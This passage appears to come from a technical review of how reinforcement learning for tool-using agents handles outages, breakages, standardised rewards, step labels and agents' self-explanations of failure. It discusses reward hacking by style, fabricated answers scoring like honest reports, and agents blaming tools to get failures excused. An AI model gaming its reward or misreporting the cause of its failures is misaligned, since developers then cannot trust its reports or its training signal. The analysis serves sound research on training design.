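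### Excusing a misjudgment

Now suppose the agent's own choice affects how often something breaks.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate if nothing breaks | 90% | 80% |
| Runs in which the action breaks the tool | 30% | 5% |
| Success rate over all runs | 63% | 76% |
| Success rate after removing the broken runs | 90% | 80% |

A broken run always fails, so the true success rate is 0.70 × 0.90 = 63% for A and 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% for the alternative. If the code treats the breakages as outages and removes those runs, A looks 10 points better when it is 13 points worse. The agent then learns to choose A, and the training log shows 90% success for an agent that completes 63% of its tasks.

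Removing a run amounts to treating it as average, since the update neither encourages nor discourages what the agent did. A removed run is therefore treated better than an ordinary failure. As training makes ordinary failures rarer, breakages become more common relative to them.

In this example, A overtakes B only if the code excuses about two-thirds of the broken runs. A quarantine rule like the one in *Explore More, Drift Less* can therefore make a fair number of errors without reversing the ranking.

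If nobody can tell the breakages from real server crashes, counting both as failures is safer here. With crashes in a further 10% of runs, the success rates would be 57% for A and 68% for B, so B would still correctly rank above A.

### When bad luck depends on the agent's choices

An exogenous event can still distort the ranking of actions if it harms some more than others. Suppose a fault has a 0.5% chance of ending a run at each step, whatever the agent does. Without faults, a careful approach that takes 50 steps would succeed 90% of the time, and a hasty one that takes 10 steps would succeed 80% of the time. If faults count as failures, the careful approach drops to 70% and the hasty one to 76%, so the agent learns to prefer the hasty approach.

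If the tools fail just as often in ordinary use, that lesson is correct, because a shorter run is safer. But if only the training servers fail, the agent has learned the wrong lesson, and the code should remove the affected runs.

Penalties for bad luck could make an agent too cautious in the same way. Suppose an agent completes a task 90% of the time with a tool and 75% of the time from memory. If outages during training ruin a fifth of the runs that use the tool, the success rate with the tool drops to 72%, and the agent learns to avoid the tool. Gupta and Joshi note that a model can learn to avoid labelling errors that depend on some property of its response, but not random ones. Their observation makes excessive caution plausible but doesn't measure it. A direct test would be to train two copies of an agent, penalise only one for the outages, and compare how often each uses the tool once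 the outages stop.

Statistical corrections for wrong labels may not help much. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that they assume independent errors and a known error rate. Errors aren't independent if faults hit long runs more often than short ones, and developers who don't log their exclusions can't know the error rate.

The opposite problem arises when the agent could have prepared for an outside event, as the shop's agent could by ordering from a second supplier. If the code removes every run in which the first delivery fails, it removes all the evidence that a second supplier is worth paying for. In the remaining runs, ordering from one supplier always costs 900 and ordering from two costs 1,000. The agent would learn to use one supplier even when a strike notice is up and the true averages are 2,500 and 1,160.

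So a failure is safe to excuse only if the agent's choices affect neither the chance of the event nor the damage it does. Counting the failure preserves the ranking under the same condition, provided the agent gets enough runs and learns from average rewards.

### Small groups and standardised rewards

In practice, training code compares a few runs at a time. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of n contains both successes and failures is

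1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

and only such groups affect the update. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 99% of the time. In groups of eight, only 8% are mixed, so the code mostly leaves the task alone. If crashes ruin 10% of runs and count as failures, 60% of groups are mixed, and about nine in ten failures are good runs that crashed. A single crash among seven successes gets an advantage of −2.65. These penalties average out over many groups if the crashes are random, but meanwhile they add noise to a task the agent has already mastered.

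Small groups bias the advantage estimate even without crashes. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that comparing a run with its own group underestimates the advantage of a success on very hard tasks and overestimates it on very easy ones. Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't remove this bias.

That division can also change which action the agent prefers. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to forecast yes-or-no events that were partly random. With standardised rewards, the models in their synthetic test learned to give the lowest possible probability to events that were less likely than not and the highest to events that were more likely than not. The average gap between forecast and actual frequency was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. In a test on real gene experiments, removing the division reduced the gap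 from 0.292 to 0.036.

All the forecasts in a group were scored against the same outcome, and dividing by the spread of their rewards changed how much each outcome counted. The shop's agent would have the same problem if all the runs in a group had the same deliveries. The table assumes that a strike notice has been posted.

| What happens | Probability | Saved by ordering from two suppliers |
|---|---|---|
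| First supplier delivers | 60% | −100 |
| First misses, second delivers | 36% | 3,900 |
| Both miss | 4% | −100 |

On average, the second supplier saves 1,340. But standardisation makes the gap between the two choices the same size in every group with the same mix of orders. A saving of 3,900 then counts no more than a saving of 100, so the first supplier wins by 64% to 36%. The agent would learn to ignore the notice even though every label was correct.

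Bereket and Leskovec solve this by leaving out the division. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, does the same and shows that standardisation can flatten or shift forecasts as well as make them overconfident. If each of the shop's runs had its own deliveries and the groups were large, the groups would all have a similar spread and the problem would nearly disappear.

### Tool failures during training

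*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests how outside faults affect training. The agent is a three-billion-parameter model that plans trips by searching a local database of flights, hotels and restaurants. During training, each tool call had a chance of returning a message that the tool was unavailable. The researchers varied this chance from 0% to 10%, then tested the trained agents without injected failures.

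At failure rates of up to 5%, the final success rate changed only slightly. At 10%, the agent learned more slowly and less steadily, and its final success rate dropped significantly, along with its other scores. Wu and colleagues attribute this to frequent failures keeping the agent from finishing successful runs, which left it too few rewards to learn from. In the study's main experiments, which had no injected failures, the same model with the same reward completed 48.2% of the test tasks.

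The example runs that prepared the models for this training averaged 9.2 tool calls. At that length, a 5% failure rate per call would give about 38% of runs at least one failure, and a 10% rate would give 62%. The agent could call a tool again after an error, which probably helped, but it was instructed to treat all tool outputs as authoritative, which may have discouraged it from retrying.

The experiment doesn't show whether removing the affected runs would have prevented the drop at 10%. It also doesn't show whether the agents became better at handling failures or more reluctant to use tools, because the final test had no failures and the reported scores measure only the finished plans.

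There are good reasons to let agents practise with outages. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites a benchmark in which injected faults cut success rates by up to 50 points. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) tested agents on fatal tool errors, where the right response is to stop. Agents trained by reinforcement learning had limited ability to stop, and agents trained by imitation almost never stopped.

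One option is to show the agent what to do after a failure. *PALADIN* (2025) injects failures into recorded runs and has GPT-5 write the recovery steps. *Bench2Robust* (2026) points out that PALADIN doesn't control whether a task is still solvable after the failure. The right label depends on whether it is. If another route exists, the agent should have found it, and the failure should count against it. If none exists, the best the agent can do is report the problem honestly, but a checker that rewards only completed tasks gives both an honest report and a fabricated answer zero.

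Training failures should also resemble the ones the agent will meet later. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach agents to diagnose and repair failed tool calls, and their repairs improved. But the training failures mostly involved problems such as missing or incorrect arguments, and the paper lists partial outages among the errors that might still arise in real use. By the same reasoning, an agent can learn little from a training server crash, which its users will never encounter.

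### Labels on single steps

A reward for the final outcome treats every step in a run alike, so one bad decision can get forty good ones penalized. Labels on single steps would be fairer, but they are scarce. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026), expert labels are too expensive to collect at scale, and researchers can't keep rerunning an agent from the same point once it has sent an email or deleted a file. The verifier Scout learned from step labels, but only to check other agents' runs.

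Gupta and Joshi's review describes some problems with step scores in mathematics, where researchers have used them for longer. Wrong reference answers affect about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a widely used set of step-by-step judgments. In one study, a small model's result on a test of school mathematics fell from 71% to 31% when it was trained to get high scores from a step-scoring model. In another, rephrasing the trained model's answers removed 43% of the gain in reward, which suggests that the model had partly learned to write in a style that scored well.

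Neither result directly shows what happens when a labeller blames the wrong step of an agent's run. Suppose a run has 50 steps and one mistake. The labeller finds the mistake 30% of the time, roughly the rate of the best models in Rahman and colleagues' tests, and otherwise picks another step at random. Each good step is then blamed only 1.4% of the time, so training on the labels still steers the agent away from the mistake.

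Labelling errors are unlikely to be random. Because the steps after a mistake often look worse than the mistake itself, a labeller may tend to blame the agent's attempts to recover. An agent trained on those labels could learn to stop trying to recover from its mistakes.

Oh and colleagues avoid labels by comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning. Their score for an action is

β × log(probability after training / probability before training)

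where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. If the trained model is optimal for its reward and penalty, this score equals the action's advantage, so a tool that happens to fail doesn't lower it. On Who&When, the score located faulty steps nearly as accurately as a method trained for that purpose.

Oh and colleagues use these scores to evaluate runs, not to train agents. Any labelling errors in the original training would also affect the scores. If that training had removed the broken runs in the two-action example, the model would have learned to prefer A, and A would get the higher score.

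### Letting agents explain their own failures

Developers could also ask the agent what went wrong, but its answer may depend on whether it thinks the failure was its own. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 ambiguous failures written by GPT-5.1. Six models explained each failure twice, once as the agent that had acted and once as an outside reviewer. In failures between two agents, the models blamed outside causes when answering as the agent but blamed the agent when answering as the reviewer in 23% to 31% of cases. They did the reverse in only 3% to 10%.

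Models were less inclined to blame a human user. In failures involving a user, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent from both points of view 94% of the time. The failures had no correct answer, so the experiment shows that verdicts were inconsistent but not which ones were wrong. Still, a model that almost always blames the agent would also be a poor source of training labels, because it would penalise agents for users' vague instructions.

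*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models often rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as their own. The effect was strongest for actions the model had just generated, and much weaker or absent for actions by other models or humans.

An agent's error may look like an excuse but have another cause. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), agents working for several companies tried to trace a fault to its source. In one setting, GPT agents were right 13.4% of the time when the fault began in their own company and 44.3% when it began elsewhere, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for each agent's distance from the point where the fault entered. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that agents were less biased than humans towards taking credit for good results and avoiding blame for bad ones.

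Training can change how readily a model attributes its failures to outside causes. Li and colleagues trained a small model on questions where they could check the cause of failure. One component retrieved evidence, and the model answered from it. They classified a failure as external if necessary evidence was missing, and as the model's own if the evidence was sufficient but the answer was wrong. The table shows how often the model attributed a failure to outside causes in the role of the agent, but to the agent in the role of a reviewer.

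| Training | Financial questions | Database questions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.4% | 10.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with all rewards | 5.4% | 10.2% |
| Without the reward for correct attribution | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Without the reward for correct answers | 15.9% | 22.8% |

Reinforcement learning without a reward for correct attribution led to worse blame-shifting than imitation alone. But leaving out the reward for correct answers had almost the same effect, so the results don't show that rewarding success teaches a model to shift blame.

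With these labels, the agent would also escape blame for some misjudgments. If evidence was missing, the failure counted as external even if the model invented an answer instead of reporting the gap.

Li and colleagues compared the model's explanations with labels it couldn't influence. If a developer instead used an agent's own postmortem to decide which runs count, the agent could get a failure removed by blaming the tool, but would be penalized for admitting a mistake. By the same reasoning as in the two-action example, excuses should then become more common relative to admissions, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Li and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this prediction.

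Developers can still use a diagnosis without letting it set the reward. *SENTINEL* (2026) identifies weaknesses from failed runs and generates practice tasks to target them. A wrong diagnosis may lead the agent to practise the wrong skill, but it doesn't let the agent escape a penalty.
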